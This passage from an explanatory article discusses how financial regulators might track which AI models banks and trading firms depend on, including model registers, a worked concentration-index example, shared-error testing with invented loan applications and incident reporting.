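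At the end of June, the Bank's Breeden signalled for the first time that agents might need their own rules, Cyprus Mail reported. When Dean asked Bailey in July whether existing, technology-neutral rules were still enough, Bailey said that trading by agents was still more talked about than done, and that big questions remained about how it would work. The FCA told the committee in October that it was not yet asking for new powers over AI, according to Legal 500.

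If Nagaraj and Lee are right, waiting for clear evidence of harm is risky, because by then many firms may already depend on one model, and switching would be slow and expensive. But regulating too early could also do harm, for example by favouring the few providers that can afford to comply. A reasonable compromise would be to collect better information now and decide in advance which findings would trigger stricter rules.

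### What a regulator would need to know

The most useful information would be a list of which firm uses which model for which task. For each important use, a regulator would need to know:

- the exact version of the model, its provider and the data centres it runs in
- how much business depends on it, such as the value of loans or payments
- what it may do without approval, and whether anyone can undo its actions
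- which fallback the firm would use, how long the switch takes and when the firm last tested it

Nagaraj and Lee propose that each firm keep a similar register of its agents. They would also track market concentration with an index that sums the squares of the models' shares. Suppose four of ten lenders use one model, three use a second and three use a third. If each lender counts equally, the index is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34. But if the first four lenders make 85% of all loans and the other two groups make 10% and 5%, the index weighted by lending is 0.74, so a regulator who only counted firms would badly underestimate the concentration.

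Britain's survey is not detailed or frequent enough for this. It runs every two years, while Bailey told the Treasury Committee that a more powerful model replaces a frontier model after two or three months. The EU has a better starting point, because DORA requires financial firms to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. But a bank's contract with a cloud company may not show which model the bank runs there, or whether it uses the model to approve loans or to write meeting notes.

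A regulator could measure how often models make the same mistakes by sending the same thousand invented loan applications to every bank's system and comparing the answers. Even a complete list of the models wouldn't provide this information. The test applications would have to include unusual cases, such as companies with postponed tax bills, and the regulator would have to change them regularly so that banks couldn't prepare for them.

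Labels on individual transactions would help in trading and payments. The Financial Policy Committee noted in November that firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. If an exchange had this information and also knew the model's name, it might discover during a fall in prices that one model was behind, say, 60% of the sell orders. The FCA also plans to extend its incident reporting to significant AI failures and near misses, so it could learn about a shared fault before it caused a large loss.

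Attackers could also use such records to identify which model to target to disrupt the most banks. Regulators would have to protect the detailed records and could publish only totals.

Regulators could use real outages to check whether the records are complete. Nagaraj and Lee recommend comparing two estimates of risk, one based on how firms have set up their agents and the other on what goes wrong. A gap between the two points to a connection that nobody has recorded. If the records show 10 banks using a provider and 25 lose service when it fails, the regulator should find out what the other 15 depend on.
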